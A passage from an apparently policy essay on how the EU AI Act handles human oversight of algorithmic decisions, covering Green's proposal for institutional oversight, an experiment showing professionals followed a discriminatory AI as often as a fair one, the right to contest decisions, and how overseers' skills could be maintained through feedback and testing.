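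Green's second objection is about incentives. If a rule says that a person makes the final decision, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to that person as the safeguard. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer for not stopping it. On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none, because without an overseer, the agency might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

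As a remedy, Green proposes "institutional oversight" in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

Green's proposal would reverse the burden of proof. The AI Act lets a deployer assign a competent person and presume that she is effective, whereas Green would require the deployer to test her first, perhaps by planting errors as Anthropic did. The proposal is harder to apply to private firms, whose purchases do not normally go to a public vote, but a regulator could ask them for the same evidence.

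### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The Commission's research centre has tested whether overseers correct an AI that discriminates, which is one of the harms Article 14 is supposed to prevent. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

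The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay money they had borrowed. The researchers then used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict who would work hard or repay. The "generic" AI used each person's gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The "fair" AI used only age, education, income and an interview score.

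Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the AIs. The researchers told those who got advice whether their AI took gender and nationality into account, and warned those advised by the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, in about 55% of cases according to Gaudeul and colleagues. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair AI this bias disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

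In a choice between two people, 55% is not far above chance, so the overseers ignored a great deal of discriminatory advice. They probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have alone, although the experiment had no AI-only group. But they ignored good advice just as often, and rejecting advice regardless of its quality reduces a system's benefits along with its harms. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had.

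The incentives may have made the overseers less fair than they would be at work. The researchers paid them for choosing applicants who performed well, not for being fair, whereas a real recruiter can be sued for discrimination. But interviews with 13 of the participants suggest otherwise. They saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

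The Commission's EU Policy Lab concluded, much as Green did, that Europe needs to move from relying on individual overseers to using a system that checks both the AI and the people.

### Accountability and the right to contest a decision

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should take part at all if following the AI would produce fewer errors, but it sets aside ethical and legal considerations. Defenders of oversight can reply that those considerations are the main reason for the law. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists "cannot bear responsibility" among AI's weaknesses. A court can question a human loan officer about her reasons, and her employer can discipline her.

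People affected by a decision also need someone to appeal to. As Gaudeul and colleagues note, EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Suppose a lender's software rejects a man's application for a personal loan because it has confused him with someone of the same name who owes money. He can show his papers to a loan officer with the authority to change the decision. Most experiments would not measure this benefit, because they give the person and the AI the same information and compare how often each is right.

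This is a good reply to anyone who would abolish oversight because of Vaccaro and colleagues' averages. It does not fully answer Green, who argues that a nominal overseer can weaken accountability by taking the blame for a system she had no real chance of correcting. It also does not answer the evidence about errors, which matters under the Act itself because the aim of oversight in Article 14 is to reduce risk.

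The right to contest a decision also supports having people review disputed cases instead of approving every case. A loan officer who reviews only the decisions that applicants dispute has a reason to doubt each one, and often has new information. The lender would still need a way to find errors that nobody appeals, because many people who are turned down will not know that the software was wrong. It could have staff closely examine a random sample of decisions.

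Either arrangement needs good records. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission discussion platform, asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI, what she had seen on the screen, how confident the AI was and which version of the model produced the advice. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs, but it does not require them to record the overseer's reasons. Recording them would help an applicant who complains and help the lender learn from its overseers.

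### Competence at the start, but no upkeep

The Act has few rules on what happens to overseers after their appointment. Article 26 requires "necessary competence" and training, but it does not require practice without the AI, periodic tests or a record of how well overseers perform. One could argue that a loan officer who has lost her skill no longer has the necessary competence, so her employer is breaking the law by keeping her in the role. But the employer has no duty to measure her skill, so the breach would likely go unnoticed. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

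A separate duty on "AI literacy" does not fill the gap. It used to require organisations to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but since the Digital Omnibus they only have to take measures to support that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level. The duty also concerns knowledge of AI, whereas an overseer needs to know the subject, such as lending or radiology, to see that an answer is wrong. Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but warnings to verify a computer's instructions did not help the students in Skitka's flying experiment.

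Even a deployer that measures performance can be misled if it checks only how much the AI helps. Heydari points out that this gap can grow because people are getting worse:

**change in the gap = change in assisted performance − change in unassisted performance**

In his example, people's score with AI falls from 90 to 85, while their score without it falls from 80 to 70. The benefit of the AI seems to rise from 10 points to 15, although people do worse both with and without it. A regulator that wanted to protect overseers' skills would have to ask for both scores, not just the difference.

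### What would build skill

Feedback is the remedy with the most support, though the evidence is tentative. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis and found that in most of them, participants had little opportunity to learn. Studies in which participants found out how their decisions had turned out tended to show better results from combining people and AI. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also had this feedback and with losses when they did not. People may need to see when an explanation has misled them before they can use explanations well. The original experiments were not designed to compare feedback with no feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

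Gaudeul and colleagues likewise recommend feedback on outcomes, along with training, clear rules on when to override the AI, and regular monitoring of overrides for bias. The lender could tell loan officers each quarter which of their overrides had ended in default. This feedback would be lopsided, however, because the lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Officers might learn to be too cautious unless they also practised on old approved loans with known outcomes.

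In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann proposes making intervention a way to learn. His designs let people change a process temporarily and see what happens, whereas a stop button only ends it. In one example, an AI warns that a pump is about to fail. The operator has a spare ready, so she ignores the warning to find out whether it is right. She could also raise the threshold for warnings and check old cases to see whether the AI would still have caught the real failures. As in his other maintenance cases, colleagues would discuss the results together, and the company could use them to reconfigure the AI. Herrmann supports the idea with examples and has not tested it in a trial. It also suits pump maintenance better than lending decisions, because loan applicants should not be harmed for the sake of an experiment.

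The EU could add some of this without amending the Act. The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and European standards bodies are still preparing the technical standards. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14. The Commission could explain in its guidelines that overseers must stay competent, and suggest that deployers test them regularly on cases with known answers, with and without the AI. It could also recommend scheduled practice where the tests show a decline.

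Such tests would cost small firms more per overseer than large ones, and they could become a formality, as double-checking medicines has in some hospitals. A regulator could limit both problems by requiring tests only where an overseer's mistake could do serious harm, and by asking for the results as well as proof that the tests took place.
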